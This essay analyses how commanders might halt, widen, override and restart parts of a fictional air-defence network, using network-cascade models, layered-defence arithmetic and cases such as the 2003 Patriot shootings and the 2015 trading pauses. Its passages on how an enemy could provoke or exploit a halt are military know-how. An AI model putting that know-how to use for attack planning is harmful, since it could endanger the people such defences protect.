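Motter (2004), in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, found that deliberately shutting down part of a network can save much of the rest. Motter simulated networks of 5,000 points that passed traffic to one another by the shortest route. A few points carried far more traffic than most, and every point could handle 1.5 times its normal load. Removing the five busiest points pushed their traffic onto others, which then failed, until only about 6 per cent of the network remained connected. When Motter switched off a well-chosen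 share of the least busy points right after the removal, before the overloads could spread, about 60 per cent remained connected.

This works because a lightly used point at the edge of a network sends and receives more traffic than it passes on for others, so removing it reduces the load on the busy points in the middle. Overloads still spread if too few points are removed, but when too many are, the removals themselves cause most of the damage.

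A halt order that names more units can therefore stop fewer overall. Suppose that disconnecting ten minor users when halting a node would keep an overload from spreading across the theatre. A rule that counted only named units would still require more approval for this than for halting the node alone, while a rule based on effective scope would require less. Since there would be no time to choose the users during an overload, planners should agree in advance which ones to disconnect.

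Motter's result applies to overload, not missing inputs. Switching off one battery won't supply tracks to another that has none. The best units to disconnect also depend on how failures spread. In the model of *Streamlined approach to mitigation of cascading failure in complex networks* (2024), a unit fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours has failed, and units with a moderate number of links spread failure the most. Units with few links have few neighbours to affect, while highly connected units can withstand the loss of any single neighbour.

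### How much a large network can lose

Planners can trace the connections in one sector by hand, but they may not know every connection in a force with thousands of systems. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) shows, for a simplified case, how much of a network can stop before the rest fails.

The model has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Links connect the units within each network at random. Each unit also has one partner in the other network, and the two depend on each other. A unit works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. Removing some power stations disables their computers. This cuts other computers off from their main cluster, which disables more power stations, and the failures go back and forth until no more units fail.

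Let p be the fraction of units left after the initial removal, a the average number of links per unit, and S the fraction still working at the end. If both networks have the same average number of links, the model's equations reduce to:

S = p × (1 − e^(−aS))²

The term e^(−aS) is the chance that none of a unit's links leads to the working cluster. To stay in that cluster, a unit has to survive the initial removal, with probability p, and have at least one link that leads to the cluster, with probability 1 − e^(−aS). Its partner needs such a link too, so the bracket is squared. Units in a single network have no partners, so the same equation applies without the square.

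The square makes a large difference. A single network keeps a working cluster as long as the surviving fraction is above 1/a. Two interdependent networks need more than 2.4554/a. With an average of four links per unit, these thresholds are 25 per cent and about 61.4 per cent. Solving the equations for four links gives these results:

| Units left after the initial removal | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two interdependent networks |
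|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | Practically none |
| 30% | 9% | Practically none |

The single network shrinks gradually as units are removed, but the interdependent pair collapses abruptly. With 62 per cent of the units left, more than a third of each network still works, yet removing another 1 per cent of the units makes both networks fail completely. If a real force behaved like this, a commander who had safely halted several groups of units would have no reason to expect that halting the next group would stop the whole force.

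Valdez and colleagues also describe a collapse that starts slowly near the threshold, where the working part hardly shrinks at first and then falls rapidly. They suggest that a small effort during the slow stage could stop the collapse. But an officer could also wrongly conclude during that stage that a halt had done no harm.

In a single network, having a few very well-connected units, or hubs, usually makes random failures less damaging. Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs make random failures more damaging in interdependent networks, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected unit in the other. For example, a command centre with hundreds of links still stops working if it loses the one generator or radio relay it depends on.

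### Whether real forces behave this way

A military differs from this model in important ways. *Robustness of double-layer group-dependent combat network with cascading failure* (Yu, Xiao and Cui, 2022) describes an attempt at a closer model. Two of the three researchers work at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy. The simulated force has units that gather information, process it, make decisions and attack, and all of them rely on a separate network of communications equipment. That equipment doesn't rely on the units, so losing an attack unit doesn't disable a radio.

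Units in this model can also tolerate some losses, since a force may have satellite links as well as several kinds of radio. With a tolerance of one half, a unit keeps working after losing one of three communications links but stops after losing three of four. This resembles the groups of substitutes in the tracing method. Raising the tolerance made the force more robust, as did giving units more spare capacity. That supports adding backup feeds, but the evidence comes entirely from simulated networks, in which each unit has a single job and distance and time don't affect communications.

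Both models treat any unit outside the main connected cluster as failed, which fits air defence badly. In the fictional theatre, they would count the guns as lost once they were cut off from the rest of the sector, although the guns could go on firing. The U.S. Army's crewed batteries likewise keep fighting when they lose contact with headquarters. The models therefore overstate the damage from lost connections. They could also understate the damage, because an enemy chooses targets deliberately, not at random.

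Valdez and colleagues say that such models show how systems might fail but do not predict what a particular system will do. Planners should therefore not use these equations to set a tier at 61 per cent of a force, or at any other threshold. The theatre also has only three nodes and twelve batteries, far too few for averages over large random networks to be much use. Planners have to work out the effective scope of each node and battery from a list of what each one needs. They should trace combinations of halts as well as single ones, since the third radar halt did far more damage than the first two.

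## Testing whether a partial halt opens a gap in a defence

Once planners have traced which systems a halt would stop, they need to know how much more damage an enemy could do during the halt. If it stops the missile batteries in one sector of the fictional theatre, that sector still has interceptor drones and guns. Whether these are enough depends on how many missiles get past them and whether the enemy can attack before the batteries are back in operation.

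### How many missiles get through

Militaries build air defences in layers so that each can stop some of what the others miss. If the layers work independently, a missile's chance of getting through the whole defence is its chance of getting past each layer, multiplied together. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, gives the formula for any number of layers. For three it is:

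L = L₁ × L₂ × L₃

L₁ is the share of missiles that the first layer misses, and so on for the other layers. If each layer in the fictional theatre stops 70 per cent of the missiles that reach it, each misses 30 per cent, and all three together miss 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. An average of 1.6 missiles out of 60 get through.

A halt removes one or more of the terms. Halting the fusion node removes two, because the drones and the batteries both need its tracks.

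| Halt | Missiles through, if the enemy spreads 60 evenly over three sectors | Missiles through, if the enemy sends all 60 at one halted sector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| One layer in one sector | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| One layer in every sector | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| The fusion node in one sector | 7.1 | 18 |

Halting a layer in one sector is as bad as halting it in all three if the enemy can send the whole raid at the weakest sector.

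Wilkening expects an attacker who faces several defended sites to concentrate on a few of them, but notes that some missiles lack the range to reach every site and that mobile launchers can rarely fire more than once a day because they have to move and hide. Countries have typically owned 4 to 15 ballistic missiles for each mobile launcher, so they could fire at most 6 to 25 per cent of their arsenal in a day. An enemy with such launchers would need at least 240 missiles to send 60 at one sector on the same day. Drones and ship-launched cruise missiles don't have this limit, so planners should use the figure for a concentrated attack unless they have good intelligence that such an attack is impossible.

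Averages also understate the loss when letting even one missile through is too many, as with a nuclear warhead. 38 North's *Layered Defenses and Interceptor Efficiency* considers an attack by 50 warheads on a defence with two layers, each of which fires two interceptors at every warhead. For a 75 per cent chance of stopping all 50, each interceptor needs a 72.5 per cent chance of hitting, or 92.4 per cent if there is only one layer. Nobody can improve an interceptor that much during a halt, so halting one of the two layers would cut the chance of stopping all 50 from 75 per cent to about 2 per cent.

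### Layers that fail together

The formula assumes that a missile that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Wilkening calls the exceptions *common-mode failures*. They include a missile that the sensors never detect, a warhead that the software mistakes for a decoy, and a command system that fails to pass the track to the interceptors. In one of Wilkening's examples, a two-layer defence against 100 warheads, failures shared by both layers had to stay below about 0.1 per cent for the results to hold. There are few ways to check this under realistic wartime conditions.

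In the fictional theatre, the obvious weakness shared by both layers is the fusion node. If it fails to track one missile in ten, six of the 60 pass both layers untouched and only the guns can stop them. The table below assumes that all 60 missiles fly at one sector.

| Layer halted in that sector | Missiles through, if the layers are independent | Missiles through, if the node misses one in ten |
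|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Drones or batteries | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Guns | 5.4 | 10.9 |

If the layers are independent, it makes no difference which one is halted. But when the other layers depend on a node that can fail, halting the guns is much worse than halting another layer, because the guns have their own radar and are the only defence against a missile the node has missed. A rule should make it hardest to halt the layer that shares the fewest inputs with the rest, because an officer might otherwise halt short-range guns readily, thinking them the least important layer.

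The 70 per cent figure could also be far too high. Wilkening reports that designers in the 1990s expected new interceptors to hit 80 to 85 per cent of the time. In the 1991 Gulf War, each Patriot interceptor apparently hit between 9 and 25 per cent of the time, and possibly less, partly because badly built Iraqi missiles broke up and swerved as they fell. If each layer stopped only 20 per cent of missiles, 31 of the 60 would get through the full defence and 38 would get through with one layer halted. The proportional increase is smaller, but the halt lets through seven or eight more missiles instead of four because the remaining layers stop so few. Planners should run the calculation with pessimistic figures as well as the manufacturer's.

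### Running out of interceptors

The formula also assumes that every layer can shoot at every missile that reaches it, but real launchers run out of interceptors. In the fictional sector, the drones engage first, and each of the four batteries has 12 interceptors ready to fire. The batteries fire two at each missile, so their 48 interceptors are enough for 24 missiles.

When 60 missiles attack, the drones stop 42 and leave 18 for the batteries, which need 36 interceptors. One battery can therefore halt without letting more missiles through, provided that the other three can reach every missile. If two batteries halt, the 24 remaining interceptors are enough for only 12 of the 18 missiles, and the number that get through the whole defence rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

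The draft allocation lets battery commanders halt two of a sector's four batteries without the sector commander's consent. With these figures, they should need consent to halt the second. The right limit depends on how many interceptors are loaded, so the sector commander should update it after every raid and every delivery of interceptors.

Halting the drones is far worse. All 60 missiles then reach the batteries, which can engage only 24 and stop about 17. The other 43 go on to the guns, and 13 get through, more than twice the 5.4 the simple formula gives. More would get through if the guns ran out of ammunition. Halting an outer layer does extra harm because it uses up the capacity of the layers behind it.

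When only a few weapons are left on either side, nobody can know in advance whether the last warheads will get through because interceptors miss or because none remain. *Monte Carlo Layered Defense Model* (Bracken, 1986) deals with this problem by simulating each warhead's path through successive layers. A sector with 48 interceptors is small enough to have the same problem, so its planners would do better to simulate several hundred raids than to rely on one average.

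### How long a halt can safely last

A gap does no harm if it closes before the enemy can use it. An enemy who notices a halt by chance must then decide to attack and get missiles to the gap. A cruise missile launched from 200 kilometres away takes about 14 minutes to arrive, including a little time to launch. If the enemy takes 10 minutes to notice the halt and 5 to decide, the first missile arrives about 29 minutes after the halt began.

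A halt lasts until the weapons are ready to fire again, which may be some time after someone lifts the order. Suppose the first missile could arrive 29 minutes after the halt begins. If the batteries shut down for 20 minutes and need 15 to restart, they are out of action for 35 minutes and exposed for the last six. If the crews stay at their consoles under weapons hold and need two minutes to receive the new order, the batteries are ready after 22 minutes, seven minutes before the first missile could arrive.

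These times are invented, and an enemy may be much faster. Attack drones already circling 20 kilometres away would arrive in about seven minutes at 50 metres per second. During a raid, the missiles are already in the air, and some operators may be able to redirect them. But if a battery's radar keeps transmitting, the enemy may never notice that the battery has stopped automatic fire.

An enemy who provokes the halt doesn't need to detect it or decide how to respond, and can even launch beforehand, so no halt is short enough to be safe. For example, the enemy could launch cruise missiles and, 12 minutes later, plant false tracks that make the batteries appear to be aiming at friendly aircraft. If the sector commander halts the batteries a minute after that, the missiles arrive a minute into the halt.

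If the enemy's trick fails, the missiles meet the full defence, as in any other raid. If it works one time in three, an average of 2.9 of the 60 missiles get through instead of 1.6. Before halting a whole layer, a commander should therefore ask whether an enemy could have produced the evidence for the halt, and should check the other radars for an incoming attack. Neither check should delay an order to hold fire on one target.

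### Gaps in real wars

Two wartime cases, an attack and a cut in a communications service, offer some evidence about how enemies and armies respond to gaps, though neither was a halt that a defender ordered.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apache Attack* (1991) describes the raid that opened the American-led air campaign against Iraq on 17 January 1991. Eight Apache helicopters destroyed two Iraqi radar sites near the Saudi border in about four and a half minutes. The sites were linked to four fighter bases and an operations centre in Baghdad. Twenty-two minutes after the raid, nearly 100 aircraft flew through the gap in Iraq's radar coverage.

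The attackers made this gap themselves, so they could schedule those aircraft long before it existed. They struck both sites at once, since a delay of even two minutes might have alerted Baghdad. They still wanted proof that the gap was open, and chose helicopters partly because the crews could see whether the radars were out of action and keep firing until they were. A cruise missile would have left them unsure. Even an enemy who provokes a halt may therefore want to confirm that it has happened, which gives the defender a reason to hide it.

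It is harder to tell how much the corridor contributed to that night's results. F-117 stealth aircraft were already deep inside Iraq and hadn't needed it. According to *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM*, published by From Balloons to Drones, most Iraqi radars couldn't detect stealth aircraft, and the country's 58 missile batteries gave only thin cover to its strategic targets. The attackers also jammed radars, released decoys and fired more than 200 missiles at radar sites. They lost one aircraft in the first wave, but nobody can say how many they would have lost without the corridor. The raid is good evidence that an enemy can exploit a gap within half an hour if it has planned in advance, but weak evidence of how much harm a defender's own halt would do, because the defender knows where that gap is and can prepare for it.

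The other case concerns Starlink, the satellite internet service from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which Ukrainian forces use to communicate at the front. The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) carries a Reuters investigation based on three people familiar with the matter. They said that in late September 2022 Musk ordered an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and long-range artillery that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit its targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that, as a result, troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav.

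SpaceX called the reporting "inaccurate" but did not identify an error. If the account is right, the cut-off stopped far more than the terminals, much as halting a fusion node would. But Ukraine was attacking at Beryslav, not defending, and the investigation describes no Russian assault that took advantage of the blackout. Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the cut-off may only have delayed the victory. Reuters could not establish exactly how long the outage lasted, so the outage can't be used to test the 29-minute estimate.

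The people who lost their connection did not know whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or something else, and Ukrainian officials who made panicked calls to the Pentagon got few explanations. Perhaps the most useful lesson for a halt rule is that anyone who halts a shared service should tell its users at once that the halt is deliberate and how long it should last. Otherwise they may spend the first minutes trying to repair working equipment instead of switching to a backup.

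### Making the gap smaller

The most obvious remedy is for neighbouring units to cover the halted one. If batteries in the next sector can reach half of the missiles that the halted batteries would have faced, the number that get through falls from 5.4 to 3.5. This would take 18 of the neighbours' interceptors, more than one battery has ready in the example, and leave them fewer for their own sector.

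The U.S. Army field manual already advises commanders to place weapons so that each can cover its neighbours' blind spots, and this support can extend to weapons that are out of operation. But according to the manual, this is difficult because the Army has few of these systems and most weapons work only with their own type of sensor. A Patriot battery uses only one radar, so adding radar coverage requires another battery. Patriot also watches only part of the sky, so a neighbouring battery may be facing the wrong way, and turning it to cover the gap could open another where it used to point.

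A milder halt that lets crews in the affected sector keep firing by hand often helps more than support from a neighbouring sector. If the crews stop 40 per cent of missiles instead of 70, about 3.2 get through, compared with 5.4 if the batteries don't fire at all. This works when the fault is in the software that chooses targets, but not when the tracks themselves are false.

Commanders can also stagger the halts. If a software repair takes an hour for each battery, repairing all four in a sector together leaves the sector with no batteries for an hour. Repairing them one at a time takes four hours but keeps three running throughout, and in the earlier example three were enough against 60 missiles. But the second battery then runs the faulty version for an hour while it waits, the third for two hours, and the fourth for three. Across three sectors, the total is 18 battery-hours. With the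 earlier fault, in which each battery misidentified one aircraft a day, the delay would cause 0.75 misidentifications on average. Crews could reduce the danger by taking the waiting batteries out of automatic fire. Staggering would be reckless, however, if the fault made launchers fire at every friendly aircraft.

Concealing a halt gives the defender more time. If the enemy takes 30 minutes instead of 10 to notice the halt, the first missile in the example arrives after 49 minutes instead of 29. The Army manual recommends that units "blink" their radars, transmitting at different times from different places, mainly so that missiles can't home in on them. Where radars go silent every day, an enemy learns little from one more silence. The halted battery can also hide the halt by keeping its radar on. But units that need to know, such as neighbouring batteries, must still be told, and concealment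 doesn't help against an enemy who caused the halt.

A crewed backup can fill the gap completely if it is in place before the halt begins. American commanders arranged something like this in Saudi Arabia shortly before the 1991 war. Their F-15 fighters had been flying defensive patrols every day, and the crews needed a break to prepare for the first attack. Grounding the F-15s would have left Saudi airspace unprotected and made Iraq suspicious, so the commanders gave the patrols to F-16s that had no part in the first attack. This both covered the gap and hid it. The case is closer to a planned partial halt than either the radar raid or the Starlink cut-off, but Iraq did not attack, so it doesn't prove that the cover would have held.

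Fighters may not be available at short notice, and if the halt was ordered because some launchers mistake friendly aircraft for missiles, any battery that still has the fault could fire on them. The sector commander should take those batteries out of automatic fire before the fighters arrive. The fighters should also rely on their own radars, in case the node's tracks are false.

### When the faulty battery is the greater danger

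These calculations cover only the harm from halting, but leaving a faulty battery running also does harm. Suppose ten friendly aircraft pass through a sector each hour, and its four batteries may have a fault that makes them fire at one in twenty of those aircraft. If half of those shots bring down an aircraft, a real fault would destroy an average of 0.25 aircraft per hour. If there is an even chance that the fault is real, the expected loss is 0.125 aircraft per hour.

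Halting all four batteries would prevent that loss, but it would let about 3.8 more missiles through if a concentrated raid came. If a missile that gets through does as much harm as losing an aircraft, the halt is worthwhile as long as the chance of such a raid is below about 3.3 per cent an hour, or roughly one raid every 30 hours. On a quiet day the commander should halt the batteries. In a week of nightly attacks, it would make sense to halt them in the morning and restart them by dusk. However, the halt itself can raise the chance of a raid, because an enemy who discovers the gap will be more likely to attack.

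A faulty battery can also open a gap if it keeps firing. If the sector's batteries fire two interceptors at each of 12 targets that don't exist, they use 24 of their 48 interceptors. This weakens the defence as much as halting two batteries would, but nobody has ordered a neighbour to cover the gap. A halt would have kept those interceptors in the launchers until the crew fixed the fault. An enemy who discovered what triggers the false targets could produce more of them and empty the launchers before attacking.

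The choice is easiest when only one battery is faulty. In the example, the other three can still handle a raid of 60 missiles, so halting the faulty one opens no gap in the defence, while leaving it on endangers every friendly aircraft within its range. Its commander should halt it at once, even in the middle of an attack.

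## Widening, overriding and lifting a halt

Halting one faulty battery weakens the defence only slightly. But if three commanders each halt their battery within an hour, the other nine batteries may have the same fault, and someone has to decide whether to halt them too. A superior may also want to cancel a local halt that looks like a mistake, and someone must eventually allow the halted batteries to fire again. If a rule covers only the original order, officers have to improvise all three decisions.

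### When separate halts share a cause

Crews will sometimes halt a battery for a harmless reason, such as a loose cable or a puzzling track. Suppose each of the fictional theatre's twelve batteries does so once in 30 days on average, independently of the others. The theatre then has one harmless halt every 60 hours, so the average number per hour, λ, is 1/60. The Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady rate, gives the chance of three or more in a given hour:

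1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

This comes to about 0.8 in a million. A computer monitoring every 60-minute period would record three harmless halts together about once in 50 years, but two together more than twice a year. Three halts within 60 minutes is therefore a sensible trigger on quiet days.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how common shared faults are. If a shared fault begins every 10,000 hours (about 14 months) and half of these faults cause three halts within an hour, the odds are about 65 to 1 that three halts within an hour have a shared cause.

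In heavy fighting, three halts are much weaker evidence of a shared fault. If tired crews each halt their battery once a day for harmless reasons, three or more halts occur in 1.4 per cent of hours, and the odds shift to nearly 300 to 1 against a shared fault. Keeping the trigger's false-alarm rate to one in a million would then require seven halts, by which time more than half the batteries would be out of action.

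A better trigger would also take into account what the halted batteries have in common. Suppose four of the twelve run a new software version, and all three halted batteries are among those four. That would happen by chance only 1.8 per cent of the time. Each report of a local halt should therefore state the battery's software version and the source of its tracks, as well as the reason for the halt.

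Even a clear pattern doesn't prove that the software is faulty. An enemy may be feeding the same false picture to several batteries, or crews may be halting because they heard that their neighbours had.

### An automatic halt or an automatic alert

When the third halt comes in, a computer could halt the remaining nine batteries immediately, or it could alert the signatories and let them decide. Under the earlier assumptions, collecting two signatures takes 1.8 minutes on average. An automatic halt would save that time, but the saving matters only if the fault can do harm within minutes.

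However, an automatic halt would also give an enemy an easy way to disarm the theatre. Fooling three batteries would switch off all twelve without anyone's approval. An alert is safer during an attack. It should go to every signatory at once, with the radar recordings from the three batteries attached. On a quiet day, the computer could also take the other nine out of automatic fire for ten minutes while the signatories decide, because the crews could still fire by hand.

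Without some count of this kind, local halts can add up to a stand-down that nobody approved. The draft allocation lets an operator take one launcher out of automatic fire and only report it afterwards. If every operator did so, the theatre would lose all its automatic missile fire without any of the signatures that a single order to halt it would need. A sector commander who expected the signatories to refuse could arrange this by asking each battery commander for a "local" halt.

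The rule should therefore add up the effective scope of all halts in force. Once the total reaches the scope of a wider tier, the rule should require that tier's signatories to confirm the combined halt by a deadline. If they refuse, the sector commanders should choose which batteries return to service, with manual firing at first. The next battery commander should still be allowed to halt, because that battery may be about to shoot down an airliner.

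### A thousand pauses without a market-wide halt

American stock markets can halt trading in a single security or across the whole market. On one morning in 2015, they halted trading in individual securities more than a thousand times without triggering a market-wide halt.

The narrow tier pauses trading in a single security. Gerig and Murphy, economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, explain the mechanism in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (2016). Each security may trade only within a band around a reference price, which follows its average price over the previous five minutes. For large stocks, the band extends 5 per cent each way for most of the day and 10 per cent in the first 15 minutes. If the best price on offer stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that security stops everywhere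 for at least five minutes.

The wide tier stops trading in all stocks when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day, according to tastylive's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers Explained*. *2020 hindsight* (von Althann, Alessi and colleagues, 2020) reports that these market-wide breakers operated four times in March 2020, having operated only once before, in 1997.

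On 24 August 2015 share prices fell sharply as the markets opened. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 trading pauses, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most such products are ETFs, funds that hold a basket of stocks and are themselves traded like a stock. The market-wide breaker did not trip because it depends on how far the index falls, regardless of how many securities have paused.

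The halts and delays also deprived traders of information they needed. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying the fund when its price is below that value and selling it when its price is above. That morning, safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange had kept nearly half of the stocks that the funds held from opening on time, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that the SEC's chair told an advisory committee that some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. A later Markets Media article notes that a pause can make prices harder to see and keep a security from recovering after a sharp drop.

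Delayed openings can't be the whole explanation, because the price of a large fund of Nasdaq stocks also swung wildly, even though every Nasdaq stock opened on schedule. Gerig and Murphy found that a surge in trading and a shortage of standing orders both contributed. The funds that most closely followed the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that followed it least, and the link persisted after the economists allowed for those two causes. A military should look for this kind of pattern when several batteries halt.

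It is less clear that anyone should have halted the whole market. About 80 per cent of exchange-traded products didn't pause, and a market-wide halt would have stopped them too. The case supports an alert based on the number of local halts more than automatic widening of a halt. In air defence, a trigger based only on aircraft lost would miss a similar cluster of halts, because crews might halt half the batteries before any battery hit a friendly aircraft.

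### Cancelling another commander's halt

Crews will soon stop ordering local halts if superiors can cancel them at will, but if superiors can never cancel one, a single mistaken officer can keep a battery out of a battle. Artillery crews face the same difficulty with check firing, the call that anyone may make to stop the guns. A private may have called it after seeing someone walk in front of a barrel. The captain outranks the private but hasn't seen the person, so it would be reckless to resume firing before asking the private about the call.

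*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for fleets of robots, offers a useful way to divide this authority. It separates the right to request an action, the right to carry it out, the right to override what another robot is doing, and the power to require a record. For example, one robot may ask another to open a secured door, but the second robot decides under its own rules whether to open it. An override is exceptional and applies only to a particular task. It may be unavailable, raise a request's priority, interrupt the other robot's work, or be reserved for emergencies.

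The researchers tested the scheme on tasks that several robots share and found fewer conflicts over authority than in designs that split each robot into several software agents. We can learn little about weapons from this result, and the scheme's delay in withdrawing authority would be dangerous in them. The withdrawal takes effect only at the next request, so a robot finishes its current task, but a halt has to take effect even when a weapon is in the middle of an engagement.

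The distinction between requesting and overriding is still useful. A sector commander could always ask a battery commander to resume and get a prompt answer. The power to insist would depend on the halt:

| Local halt | When a higher commander may cancel it |
|---|---|
| Hold fire on one target | After identifying that target as hostile from a source other than the one in doubt |
| A launcher or battery out of automatic fire | After hearing the reason, with evidence that there is no fault or that the defence needs the weapon despite the danger |
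| A stop because of danger to the crew | After the crew reports that the danger is over |
| Tracks that the fusion node's crew has marked as unreliable | One track at a time, after checking each against a separate radar |

Automatic fire should resume only after an engineer confirms that there is no fault or the sector commander judges that the defence needs the battery anyway.

The earlier example of a 60-missile raid on one sector shows how that judgment might work. About 3.2 missiles get through when the four batteries fire by hand, and 1.6 when they fire automatically. Suppose five friendly aircraft will cross the sector in the next half hour, the suspected fault makes launchers fire at one in twenty of them, and half of those shots bring down an aircraft. Even if the fault is certain, restoring automatic fire would stop 1.6 more missiles and lose 0.125 aircraft on average, so the override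 is worthwhile if losing an aircraft does as much harm as letting a missile through. If the fault instead makes launchers fire at every friendly aircraft, the expected loss is 2.5 aircraft and the crews should keep firing by hand. Sending the friendly aircraft around the sector would be better still, if there is time.

An order overriding a halt should state which battery it covers and why, and it should expire after a fixed period. During that period, the battery's operators should still be able to hold fire on any single target. The battery commander could halt the battery again on new evidence, but repeating a halt on the same evidence would lead the commander and the overriding authority to keep reversing each other's orders.

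A crew needs to check that an order to resume fire is genuine before obeying it, because a forged one could lead them to shoot down a friendly aircraft. They can obey a warning to hold fire on one target without checking it first.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Two friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq show that a badly designed halt can make the restart the most dangerous moment. The fullest account is Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of its operators after the incidents.

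In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The Army had reason to worry about shooting down friendly aircraft well before the war. In August 1993 the military tested Patriot and other air-defence systems in crowded airspace. A National Research Council report on the test, quoted by UPI (2003), found "unacceptably high levels of (simulated) fratricide". Hawley had also warned in a 1992 working paper about relying on automation in air defence, and tried without success to persuade Army developers not to use Patriot's automatic mode.

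On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. According to The National Interest's *Fact*, the British ultimately blamed a fault in the Tornado's identification signal, but in an unofficial account the cause was misidentification by the Patriot system.

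Commanders responded with a partial halt. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing, but left the system in automatic mode, so the earlier steps toward a launch kept running. Hawley thinks they wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed this false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. At the battalion's command post, the *tactical director*, the officer supervising the batteries' engagements, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired at the false track.

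The interceptor's own seeker then searched for a missile that was not there and found a U.S. Navy F/A-18. Fox News reported that the aircraft was on a bombing run near Karbala and that its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

| State of the battery | Engagement mode | Launchers | Result of a false missile track |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Tornado was lost | Automatic | Standby | No launch until someone makes a launcher ready |
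| After the order of 2 April | Automatic | Ready | A launch, unless an operator stops it |
| A safer way to prepare | Semi-automatic | Ready | A launch only if an operator authorises it |

Hawley does not know whether the tactical director was unaware of the mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not ending the engagement after the launch, but Hawley considers this unfair hindsight. The crews had followed their Army training, which taught them to trust the system. Regardless of individual blame, the procedure used one command both to prepare the launchers and to let them fire.

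After the narrow halt failed to prevent a second shooting, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, widened it to the whole Patriot force. Batteries could no longer fire without the Air Force's specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, but the wider halt might have let one through. An intermediate order to keep the launchers ready but switch off automatic mode would have let crews shoot at aircraft by hand. It would have been much less useful against ballistic missiles, which Hawley says need more automation than semi-automatic mode provides.

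### What should happen before a restart

The first condition for a restart is that time alone should never trigger it. American regulators moved toward this rule for trading pauses after the market turmoil of August 2015. Previously, if a security's main exchange had not found a reopening price within ten minutes of a pause, every other trading venue could resume without one. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twelfth Amendment* (2016) describes the exchanges' proposal that the pause last until the main exchange reopened the security, and that nobody trade it without a new price band.

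The SEC approved the change in January 2017. According to its order (Federal Register, 2017), the exchanges expected fewer securities to pause again soon after reopening. By the same reasoning, a deadline on a weapons halt should force the signatories to decide, and the halt should continue until they do.

The second condition is evidence about the fault that prompted the halt. Crews can gather it by letting the software classify aircraft while people decide every shot. In the earlier example, a software fault made each battery misidentify one aircraft a day. If the fault remained, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of three battery-days without an error. All twelve batteries can supply that much evidence in six hours, compared with three days for one. Even a healthy battery errs about once a month, so there is a 10 per cent chance that a good repair will produce an error during the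 test. Engineers should therefore examine each error before rejecting the repair. A fault that makes launchers fire at every friendly aircraft would show up within minutes.

Returning the Boeing 737 MAX to service was far more demanding. Two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on a faulty reading from one sensor and pushed the nose down. The U.S. regulator let the model fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. Airlines had to install software that compares two sensors, test the sensors on each aircraft and fly it without passengers. Pilots had to train in a simulator. European regulators followed in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

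These conditions covered the design, each aircraft and its pilots. The Patriot launchers returned to ready status ten days after the first shooting, with no comparable checks. An air defence can't wait 20 months during a war, but unlike a passenger airliner, it can return to service in a restricted form while the checks continue.

A faster example comes from AI. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a method of bypassing their safeguards. Perez recounts that the company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a classifier that blocked the bypass. The condition for restarting matched the stated reason for stopping. But blocking one known bypass is little evidence that no others exist, just as fixing one kind of misidentification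 does not show whether the software makes others.

For a sector halted over suspected software, a restart could follow this order:

1. Each crew confirms at its own console that automatic fire is off.
2. The fusion node restarts, and its crew compares its tracks with separate radar reports and with the known positions of friendly aircraft.
3. One battery makes its launchers ready, with its crew deciding every shot.
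4. The other batteries follow, while crews record where the software's classifications differ from their own.
5. The sector commander restores automatic fire to one battery at a time, by a separate order that names the battery and the mode.

The node comes first because the batteries need its tracks. Crews should read back the mode before acting on any order, so that a launcher crew doesn't take "ready" as permission to fire when the sender meant only "prepare". Unless a raid leaves no choice, they should finish these steps before a threatening track appears, so that they aren't still working out a battery's mode while deciding whether to shoot.

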